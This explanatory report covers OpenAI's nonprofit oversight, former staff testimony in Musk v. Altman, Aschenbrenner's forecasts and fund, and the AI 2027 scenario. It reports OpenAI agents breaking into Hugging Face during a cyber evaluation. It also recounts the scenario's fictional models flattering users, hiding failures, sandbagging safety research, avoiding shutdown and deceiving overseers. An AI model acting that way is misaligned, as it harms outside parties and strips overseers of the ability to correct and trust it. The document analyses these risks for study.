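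Other campaigners also pressed the attorneys general, sometimes for different outcomes. Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted the nonprofit dissolved, arguing that it had become a rubber stamp for the business (Public Citizen's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Should Not Be Allowed to Receive $100B Stake*). EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California civic groups, was more concerned with getting the nonprofit full value for its assets. The coalition describes itself as one of the driving forces behind Bonta's investigation and OpenAI's retreat (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). At least one term, the requirement in California's memorandum that OpenAI keep working to reduce risks to teenagers, came from the attorneys general's own concerns. *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two wrote to OpenAI's board that September about chatbots' conversations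 with children and news reports linking similar conversations to suicides.

The former staff's strongest claim to have influenced the outcome concerns the Charter. The amicus brief and both letters emphasised its promise to stop competing, and a lawyer in Jennings's office later described the Charter as "one of the key concessions". But the Charter had been on OpenAI's website since 2018, so the attorneys general could have thought of it without help. Hedley was the only former employee to sign the follow-up letter in May and the November statement, and lawyers and professional advocates did much of the work. The other former staff mainly lent their names, which was still valuable because they could say what OpenAI had promised them. The campaign also had consequences for some of the organisations involved, as OpenAI subpoenaed several of its nonprofit critics in 2025.

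### The arrangement in 2026

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has used some of its new authority. Kolter testified at Musk's trial that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model's release. He said its requests for more information had held up other releases, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. He did not give enough detail for outsiders to tell whether the delays were important.

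The attack on Hugging Face in July was a harder test. Not For Private Gain (2026), the group's September review, describes the decisions that led up to it. OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, without the monitors that read the models' reasoning. These were the kind of safety and security decisions the October terms were meant to govern. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation.

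The committee had four part-time volunteers and no permanent staff when Whitmer spoke about it in late 2025. The review found no public evidence that the nonprofit had since hired anyone to oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. OpenAI had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but they sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, and each runs a company that is a notable OpenAI customer. By early September, Kolter was still the only director who served on the nonprofit's board alone. The terms gave OpenAI until late October to add another.

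The review also checked OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so it did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. Nor did it specify safeguards for a model at the highest risk level, although OpenAI had just placed its new model, GPT-6 Astra, at that level for cyberattacks. The company had promised an update in August. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a critic of the original deal, asked Bonta to reopen it, citing evidence from Musk's trial, and to order an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

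A stock-market listing would test the nonprofit's control again. Fortune (2026) put the nonprofit's stake at 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, so the nonprofit's power to appoint directors depends on a special class of shares. Its board can give those shares up. California's attorney general would get 21 days' notice of any change that took away the nonprofit's right to appoint directors, but the memorandum does not give the office a veto.

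## Former staff under oath in Musk v. Altman

On May 7, 2026, Rosie Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A year earlier the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had refused an amicus brief from Campbell and eleven other former employees because it made factual assertions. As a witness, Campbell could make such assertions, but she also had to answer questions from OpenAI's lawyers, and some of her answers helped the company.

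### What Musk wanted

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. His lawyer Steven Molo argued that these gifts created a charitable trust, which legally required OpenAI to use them for the purpose Musk intended, and that OpenAI breached this trust by turning to a for-profit business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Musk also accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of helping them.

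Musk asked the court to remove Altman as chief executive and unwind the 2025 restructuring. Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup* reported that he also wanted up to $180 billion moved from OpenAI's for-profit arm to its nonprofit parent, while other reports put the figure at $150 billion. His lawyers said he did not want the money for himself. The judge replied that the case depended on his claim for damages. When Molo told the jury in his closing argument that "we are not asking for money", she ordered him to retract the statement or drop the claim, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

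Musk stood to gain from winning even if he received no money. In 2023 he launched xAI, a for-profit competitor to OpenAI that is now part of his company SpaceX. A win would have removed OpenAI's chief executive and complicated its stock-market listing while Musk's own company was planning one. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told jurors that Musk was nursing "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle (Fortune (2026)).

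Musk's self-interest made his argument about safety hard to take at face value, though he could still have had a good case. He testified that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported. By that reasoning, his own company, xAI, could not be safe either. He tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

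### Rosie Campbell on the safety teams

Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, told the jury that the company had two teams working on long-term safety. One was Superalignment, where William Saunders had worked. The other was her own team, AGI Readiness, which studied how the world should prepare for AGI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that her team was particularly worried about a few companies controlling most of the world's AI capability.

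OpenAI closed both teams in 2024. About half of Campbell's team left instead of taking other jobs at the company, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Campbell was among them because she saw no other job there that would let her continue the work she cared about. She thought OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without that work.

She was well placed to describe the closure of her own team and the choice its members faced. Her wider claim that OpenAI had come to focus less on research and more on products is an impression, though other former staff shared it. She also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return in November 2023 had less experience of AI safety than those they replaced.

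When the board dismissed Altman, Campbell signed the letter in which some 700 employees demanded his return. She told the jury that she signed because she thought OpenAI would fall apart without him and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

Her fear was reasonable. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had tried to bring Altman and Brockman to Microsoft so that they would not start a competitor. He wanted to "hang onto the band", according to live courtroom notes by the Verge reporters Field and Lopatto (2026). The letter's signers wrote that they might move to Microsoft, so Campbell had signed a threat that she hoped nobody would carry out. Her reasons for signing weaken the letter as evidence that the staff trusted Altman, which it is often cited to prove. Nobody knows how many others signed for similar reasons.

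On cross-examination, one of OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took huge amounts of computing power, such as OpenAI had obtained through Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The April 2025 letter to the attorneys general had made much the same point. The weakness in both arguments is that a lab that falls far behind may have little influence. Campbell's job gave her no special knowledge of whether OpenAI could have stayed influential with less money.

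She also said that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's. She never worked at xAI, so this was an outsider's opinion, but it was awkward for Musk, whose lawyers had called her. If his lawsuit had crippled OpenAI, a lab she considered less careful might have benefited, a point that a brief supporting Musk would probably have left out.

OpenAI's lawyer then asked Campbell, "Do you have any idea how you ended up in this courtroom?" Musk's team objected and the lawyer withdrew the question. Lopatto had wondered the same thing, since Campbell had been neither a director nor an executive and had seen no decision that affected Musk's donations. This is a fair objection to Campbell's relevance, though not to her accuracy. Lopatto also found it hard to take Campbell seriously because Lopatto does not believe AGI is possible. OpenAI could hardly use that argument, since its own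 mission is about AGI.

### Mira Murati's deposition

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer and briefly its chief executive after the board removed Altman. She left in 2024 and now runs Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up. On May 6 the court played a recording of her pretrial deposition.

Murati said she had been concerned about "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She also said Altman had pitted executives against one another and undermined her in her job, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

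Her most specific accusation was that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by the internal safety board, which was meant to review new models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Natasha McCauley, a former director, described what appears to be the same episode and named the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, which also came up at the trial, was a separate matter.

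Murati is a much better witness on this point than more distant critics of Altman's honesty, because he made the statement to her. Her testimony shows that she, a senior colleague, stopped believing him about a safety check. It doesn't prove that he lied, since he could have misunderstood the lawyers.

Although the board had removed Altman partly because of problems that Murati had raised, she testified that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and wanted him to remain chief executive, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". On November 19, 2023, two days after his dismissal, Altman texted her that Nadella and others were anxious, and she replied, "Directionally very bad" (The Ringer (2026)). The Verge wrote in its headline about her deposition that her evidence would "mostly confuse her own story".

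Murati could consistently believe both that Altman misled colleagues and that removing him overnight would destroy the company. Her evidence supports the board's complaint about Altman more than its decision to remove him when it did. Her new company competes with OpenAI, which gives her a reason to damage him, but her testimony that she wanted him to stay helped him.

### The former directors and Ilya Sutskever

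McCauley and Helen Toner also testified by recorded deposition. As former directors, both were defending their own vote to dismiss Altman.

McCauley said she joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" that its structure could resist pressure from investors. Resisting that pressure depended on executives keeping the board informed, and she came to doubt what Altman told her. She described "repeated crisis events" and a "culture of lying" that others at the company had copied from him.

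Much of McCauley's account came from others. She said that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had emailed her dozens of pages of examples of chaos that he blamed on Altman's behaviour or lies. Sutskever also testified at the trial. The board had heard about problems from Murati as well. Jurors heard several people call Altman dishonest, but their accounts overlapped, so McCauley's added less evidence than it seemed to.

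Toner said the directors had often learned of important OpenAI news from Twitter, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Questioning also revealed that the board had not let Altman or Brockman give their side before it acted, had not looked at their personnel files, and had not consulted Microsoft or any other investor. While Altman was out, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Toner said this had been worth considering among a set of difficult options.

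Another former director, Shivon Zilis, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. She testified that the board had been extremely concerned that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board. But according to Lopatto, Zilis's evidence also established that there were no known conditions on Musk's donations, which was a serious problem for a claim that depended on their purpose.

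### OpenAI's witnesses

To defend its safety record, OpenAI relied on people still at the organisation. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit above safety. He said that about 200 people worked on safety, in teams covering subjects such as safeguards and preparedness. Campbell was talking about the closure of two teams that dealt with more distant risks, so both accounts can be true.

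Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that Musk told a staff meeting in February 2018 that he was leaving to pursue AGI separately. Achiam, then in a junior role, objected that a race to build AGI would be unsafe, and Musk called him a "jackass". Achiam's colleagues, including Amodei, gave him a golden trophy shaped like a donkey's backside. Musk's lawyers said the trophy was irrelevant, but the judge let the jury see a photograph of it. The trophy dated from the time of the quarrel, which made it better evidence than most of the recollections at the trial.

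Musk's lawyer then asked Achiam about his shares, which Achiam said were worth more than $50 million. An OpenAI employee who called Musk reckless outside court would not normally disclose the value of their shares.

Molo also used the evidence of former staff and directors to question Altman, asking him about what Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had said. Altman can ignore a former employee's post on X, but at the trial he answered under oath. Asked whether people he did business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He acknowledged a "breakdown of trust" with the board but said he had not been trying to deceive it.

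### The verdict and its ground

On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The time limits on his claims were two to three years, and he did not sue until 2024. OpenAI argued that he had known about and supported plans for a for-profit subsidiary years earlier, and had objected only when the company became a strong competitor to xAI. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Gonzalez Rogers. She adopted its finding the same day and dismissed Musk's claims, which also ended the claim against Microsoft.

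OpenAI won because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury did not decide whether Altman had lied, whether OpenAI had neglected safety or whether closing Campbell's team had betrayed the mission, so it did not need to consider the former staff's evidence. Most of that evidence concerned 2023 and 2024, and Campbell could not have known when Musk first had reason to sue.

Even a verdict on the merits might have resolved little about safety. *Musk v. Altman live updates*, by Ortutay and O'Brien, reported that the judge had warned the lawyers not to get sidetracked by the dangers of AI. The jury would have had to decide whether Musk's donations created a trust and whether OpenAI had breached it. Musk's lawyers probably presented so much testimony that Altman misled his colleagues because it might make jurors less willing to believe him on those questions.

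Musk wrote on social media that he planned to appeal. He would first have to overturn the finding that he sued too late, which he could do without any court considering the former employees' evidence. A new trial might then consider that evidence. Meanwhile, others can use the sworn testimony, as EyesOnOpenAI did in its May request to California's attorney general. The finding that Musk sued too late does not bind the attorney general, who was not a party to the case.

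## Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, became famous for a forecast based almost entirely on public data, whereas the former staff who testified in Musk v. Altman described things they had seen at the company. In June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him, he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, that far more powerful systems would soon follow, and that the US government would end up running the effort. He also started an investment fund with the same name to bet on the forecast.

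Like William Saunders, Aschenbrenner was on OpenAI's Superalignment team. He says OpenAI fired him for asking outside experts to comment on a safety research document, which the company considered a leak of sensitive information (The New Atlantis, *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*). He also says OpenAI told him that his 2023 memo to directors about weak security was a major reason. OpenAI told the New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure. Neither side has published the research document, so outsiders can't tell whether he gave away anything secret.

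### Counting the orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. Language models have improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more computation, so Aschenbrenner counts how many OOMs developers have added and how many they are likely to add next. If they add as many in the next few years as they did in the last few, he expects a similar improvement.

In the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he begins with training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Using estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, he calculates that GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times more compute than GPT-2 had four years earlier. Over the longer run, training compute has grown by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, which means it has roughly tripled annually.

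He then adds algorithmic efficiency. Better methods let a developer get the same performance from less compute, and in image recognition they reduced the compute needed by about half an order of magnitude a year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch found a similar rate for language models. Because a tenfold reduction has about the same effect as ten times the hardware, he combines the two into a single total he calls effective compute.

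Aschenbrenner leaves a third source of progress, which he calls "unhobbling", out of the total because he can't measure it on the same scale. Unhobbling means changes that let people get more out of an existing model, such as giving it tools or letting it work through a problem step by step. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that better training and tools raised one GPT-4 base model's success rate on a set of tasks from 5% to nearly 40%.

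Four years of growth at 0.5 plus 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year comes to 4 OOMs, or a factor of 10,000. Aschenbrenner's best guess for the end of 2027 was about 5, or a factor of 100,000. Much of the gap arises because he counts from the end of GPT-4's training in August 2022. That makes the period five years and four months, which gives about 5.3 OOMs at his rates.

Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. The last column of the table applies these rates to the same period.

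| Growth in OOMs | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Aschenbrenner's forecast to the end of 2027 | Epoch's rates, August 2022 to December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 | 3.2–3.7 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3 | about 2.4 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 | 5.6–6.1 |

Epoch's rates imply slightly more growth than Aschenbrenner's best guess, but the largest known training runs have grown at about the speed he assumed. Epoch estimated that training took about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, an increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude in just under three years.

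The count has also become a less reliable guide to ability. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 took less compute to train than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI got more from extra training on a smaller base model.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from orders of magnitude of effective compute to human abilities. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and says another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert researcher. He admits the analogy is "highly imperfect". GPT-4 could outscore most high-school students on exams but could not do many things that any of them can, so it is unclear what an equal jump from there would produce.

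### Where the forecast stands at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner's hardware forecast has been accurate so far. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he expected the largest training cluster in about 2026 to match a million of Nvidia's H100 chips and draw about 1 gigawatt of power. The largest sites now hold about 400,000 newer chips, which do roughly the work of a million H100s and draw about 900 megawatts. Epoch's September 2026 ranking put the largest operating AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. His forecast for about 2028 is much harder to meet, because it requires a 10-gigawatt cluster.

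He was also right about much of the unhobbling. He complained in June 2024 that models did not think before they answered, could not use a computer as a person does, and could not work alone for long. Three months later, OpenAI announced o1, which reasons at length before it answers. It beat the human experts OpenAI had recruited to answer GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions that Aschenbrenner had expected models to master within a generation or two. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents could plan and carry out a break-in at another company.

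Aschenbrenner's main claim was that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the company used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. AI has not replaced researchers, but the share is rising fast enough that the forecast could still come true in the year that remains. Aschenbrenner wrote that the last 10% of the job might be particularly hard to automate.

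### Data and power

The objection Aschenbrenner took most seriously was that labs were running out of text to train on. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments models process, and he estimated that a large public copy of the web held only about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Training on the same text repeatedly helps, but the gains almost disappear after about 16 repetitions.

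He replied that models learn inefficiently, like students who skim a textbook once and never try the exercises. He expected labs to find ways for models to practise, as AlphaGo had done by playing millions of games of Go against itself, though he called this a guess and saw "a very real chance things stall out". The labs did turn to training models on problems with checkable answers, which supported his guess.

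Power is a slower problem to solve. If the trend continued to 2030, a single cluster would need 100 gigawatts, more than 20% of current US electricity production, which had grown by barely 5% in a decade. Aschenbrenner thought natural gas could supply it. He calculated that about 1,200 new wells would be enough and that 40 rigs could drill them within a year. He estimated that the power stations would cost about $100 billion, and he blamed climate commitments and slow permitting for holding back construction. His figures show that enough gas exists, but not that a company could get the turbines, permits and transmission lines on his schedule.

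His argument also implies that progress will slow if AGI does not arrive soon. Spending on AI cannot keep growing tenfold every few years, because it would soon exceed what the economy can afford. He therefore thought AGI was likely this decade, and that if it did not arrive within five to ten years it "might be a long way out".

### Automated researchers

The second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, is about what happens once AI can do AI research. Aschenbrenner expects tens of millions of advanced chips to be in use by 2027. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, those chips could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading lab in 2024. They would only have to speed up algorithmic progress tenfold to fit a decade of it, about five orders of magnitude, into a year. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues later built their AI 2027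 scenario around a similar feedback loop.

Researchers also need chips for experiments, and 100 million artificial researchers would have to share the same supply. Aschenbrenner answers that they would make fewer mistakes, predict more results in advance and test more ideas at small scale. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs and pointless experiments could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

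Aschenbrenner thought the best counterargument came from his friend James Bradbury, who pointed out that tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning yet contribute little to progress at the leading labs. If adding researchers would speed up progress so much, the academics should already be speeding it up. They may contribute little because they know less than lab staff, but their lack of chips is at least as likely an explanation, and automated researchers would also be short of chips, though less severely.

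New ideas also get harder to find. Aschenbrenner argues that a millionfold increase in research effort is far larger than the increases that have kept progress steady in the past, so the extra effort and the growing difficulty are unlikely to cancel out exactly. That is a good reason to doubt that progress would continue at the same speed, but it could still surge for a few months and then fade. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses an economic model to examine whether software improvements alone could keep the process going. In such models, it continues only if AI gets better at research faster than the remaining research gets harder.

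### Chinese theft and the government project

Aschenbrenner thinks the US could lose its AI lead through theft. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he writes that labs guard their work as if it were "random SaaS software", or ordinary subscription software. China could take a finished model or the research ideas behind it, and the ideas are harder to protect. RAND, a policy research organisation, later extended its security framework to cover these ideas, which it noted are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

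Aschenbrenner expected the national security agencies to step in, and "some form of government AGI project" to exist by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a start-up could not handle superintelligence, and that an authoritarian state that built it first would gain a decisive military advantage. He thought a lead would give the US time to slow down at dangerous moments.

Aschenbrenner's critics worry that his proposal would start the race he fears. If Washington announced that it was racing for a decisive military advantage, Beijing would have an obvious reason to join in, and the lead that was supposed to leave time for caution would shrink. Aschenbrenner replies that China will recognize AI's importance whatever the US says. He may be right, but an announced race would probably make that happen sooner. Some other former lab employees want governments to slow AI development instead.

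Security also conflicts with speed. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on LessWrong, agrees with Aschenbrenner that labs are far from able to keep out a state, but argues that the security needed to do so would slow research a lot. A government project would face the same choice. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a policy report, warns that data centres built with existing parts could contain Chinese sabotage devices, and that moving the supply chains to the US would take years.

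That report also contains some of the best evidence of Aschenbrenner's influence in Washington. Its footnotes link to his essays, a September 2024 post in which Ivanka Trump recommended *Situational Awareness* to her followers, and the 2024 annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. That November, the commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI.

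The commission's proposal resembles Aschenbrenner's, but writers had compared AI to the Manhattan Project before him, and the commission's advice does not bind Congress. Policy writers and academics read his work, and he discussed it at a Stanford seminar in September 2024 (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024). But the evidence doesn't show that officials changed a policy because of it. The leading labs still belonged to their shareholders at the end of 2026.

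### How much came from inside OpenAI

Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote at the front of *Situational Awareness* that everything in the collected essays came from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or "SF-gossip". This is broadly true of the forecast. He took his figures from Epoch, academic papers, published prices and analysts' estimates of chip supplies, and anyone could have made the same calculation.

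"Situational Awareness" draws on gossip, including rumours of a $100 billion Microsoft and OpenAI cluster. Its claim of a tenfold acceleration relies on estimates by Aschenbrenner's colleagues of how much compute better researchers could save, and those estimates are also private.

Aschenbrenner's time at OpenAI matters most to the security chapter of "Situational Awareness", because he had seen how the directors responded to his memo, though he could not publish the details. Similar warnings from other OpenAI staff support him on security more than any trend line could.

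Aschenbrenner opened the essays by saying that perhaps a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was coming, and that he was one of them. The opening presents him as an insider sharing a secret, although the figures he used were public.

### The fund

Aschenbrenner started his fund with about $225 million in 2024, alongside Carl Shulman, a researcher he had thanked in the essays. The backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, according to the German investors' article *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*. The fund gained 193% after fees in 2025 and 439% in the first half of 2026. By early July it had about $45 billion in assets, including borrowed money and stakes in private companies.

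The fund lost 67% in July, when AI hardware shares fell. According to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold*, it lost money both on shares it owned in the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Kioxia, which fell by 55% to 65%, and on its bets against software companies, some of which rose by as much as 50%. Reports differ on how much the fund had borrowed. It sold about $16 billion of listed shares in one block, and several reports name the buyer as Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm. The fund then stopped borrowing.

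The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, took these figures from press accounts of Aschenbrenner's November 24 letter to investors. They are consistent with the earlier results, since a fund that is up 439% and then loses 65% is still up about 89%.

The fund's last public list of holdings covers September 30. Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* reports that the fund had about $441 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing, and smaller stakes in CleanSpark, IREN, Bitdeer and Fermi. It also held options that would pay off if other AI-related shares rose, including those of the computing company Nebius and the power company Bloom Energy. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24*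 reports that all of these holdings had fallen by mid-November, and SharonAI lost 58% in October alone. The filing doesn't show whether Aschenbrenner had sold any of them by mid-November.

He also kept a large stake in Anthropic through the July sale. When Anthropic listed its shares, the fund's portfolio shifted to about 70% listed and 30% private holdings, according to am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*, a Hong Kong report that cites the Wall Street Journal.

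The losses have not made him more cautious about AI. In the essays he expected superintelligence by the end of the decade, and in the November letter he expects it in 2028, "barring a regulatory ban". He also predicts that Claude will automate 95% of Anthropic's research by November 2027.

Aschenbrenner probably believes his forecasts, as he has put a great deal of money behind them and could face legal trouble for misleading investors. But he also profits if other people believe them. Unlike Andrew Ho's warning about OpenAI's valuation, his forecasts tend to raise the value of what he owns. A ban on superintelligence, which some politicians now want, would hurt his fund. Even the 2024 essays made an investment argument, that "barely anyone is pricing all this in".

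The fund's results are a poor test of the forecast. Shares in chip and power companies can rise because investors expect AGI, whether or not it is coming, and they can crash while AI keeps improving, as they did in July. Readers can check Aschenbrenner's compute figures for themselves, so his financial interest matters more for claims that rest on his judgement, such as his claim that automated researchers would make progress ten times faster with the same chips.

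## Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI 2027 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in the same month as Leopold Aschenbrenner, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* draws on trends similar to those Aschenbrenner used to argue that AI would soon be doing AI research, but presents them as a story with dates and numbers so that readers could later check it against events. The story follows a fictional company until its AI either kills nearly everyone or leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

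Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI, according to the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he set up after leaving. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) adds that he wrote detailed internal reports on how the race to build AGI might unfold. He also worked on evaluating dangerous capabilities, according to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. He resigned because he thought the company was acting recklessly, and he refused to sign its exit agreement.

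None of the published biographies of Kokotajlo's co-authors mentions a job at a frontier lab. Eli Lifland is a forecaster who ranks first on RAND's all-time forecasting leaderboard. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard student who specialised in AI hardware. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it readable. His Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* also introduced the wider team, which included Jonas Vollmer, whose investment firm had bought an early stake in Anthropic.

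Many readers took *AI 2027* seriously because of a rougher scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, that Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI. More than a year before ChatGPT, he foresaw models that reason step by step in text, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on chip exports. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet among rival political camps, which has not happened in the way he described. His co-authors on *AI 2027* concede that he got many things wrong but call the 2021 scenario surprisingly successful overall. They are not neutral judges, though few people in 2021 were predicting export controls.

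### What happens in the scenario

The fictional company OpenBrain decides to build AI that is good at AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by 50%, so a week's work yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027. Chinese spies steal a copy a month later, and OpenBrain and the White House then feel less able to slow down.

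In the scenario, Agent-3 fully automates coding in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold, because the company still lacks good judgement about which experiments to run and doesn't have enough chips to run them. By September Agent-3's successor, Agent-4, is better than any human at AI research, and 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

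Agent-4 also deceives its makers. OpenBrain trains its models to succeed at difficult tasks and to be honest, but it can check honesty only on questions with clear answers. On other questions, training rewards answers that look honest. Agent-3 learns to flatter people and hide its failures. After much more training, Agent-4 develops its own goals, roughly to keep doing research and avoid being shut down, and it plans to build a successor to serve them.

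The safety team catches Agent-4 with tests designed to uncover sabotage and deception. When researchers add random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at some safety research, which suggests the original had been deliberately doing that work badly. Tools that read the model's internal activity also show it thinking about deception more often than its work requires. Each finding has an innocent explanation, and the Chinese competitor is two months behind. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and a joint committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model.

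In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which is loyal to it, and Agent-5 wins over officials by being extremely useful. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty and agree on a shared successor that is a compromise between the AIs, not the countries. The successor releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone.

In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the Agent-4 copies from their shared memory and questions them separately about their research. They give contradictory answers, and the company shuts them down. Its next model, Safer-1, has to reason in readable English, which makes it much slower at research than Agent-4. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president uses emergency powers to move most of the computing power of five American competitors to the company. People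 stay in charge, but a handful of them hold nearly all the power. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary from 80,000 Hours, describes this outcome as an irreversible concentration of power.

AI 2027 argues that an AI that disagreed with its makers would probably sabotage them quietly rather than break out, because people would notice an escape. OpenAI's agents were much less subtle when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That attack was a failure of control, but it lacked the patient long-term plan that makes the scenario's Agent-4 so dangerous. It therefore supports the scenario's general concern more than its account of how a model would deceive people.

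### From time horizons to an automated coder

The date of March 2027 comes mostly from a trend that METR measured. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extended this trend to a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, but much faster and more cheaply. A second method estimated when models would master a set of research engineering tasks, then added time for everything those tasks left out.

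The authors later switched to a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

AI 2027 uses time horizons at 80% success, while METR's headline figures are usually at 50%. In spring 2026 the best models had a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours and an 80% horizon of perhaps 3 hours. If horizons double every 4 months, getting from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes about 7 doublings, or 28 months, which gives July 2028. Starting from 3 hours, it takes about 9.4 doublings, or 38 months, which gives spring 2029.

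The forecast date also depends on the target horizon. Until April 2026, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three working years. He then cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles steadily every four months, this change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. Nobody has measured what horizon a model would need to replace a company's engineers, and the authors admit it's possible that no finite horizon would be enough.

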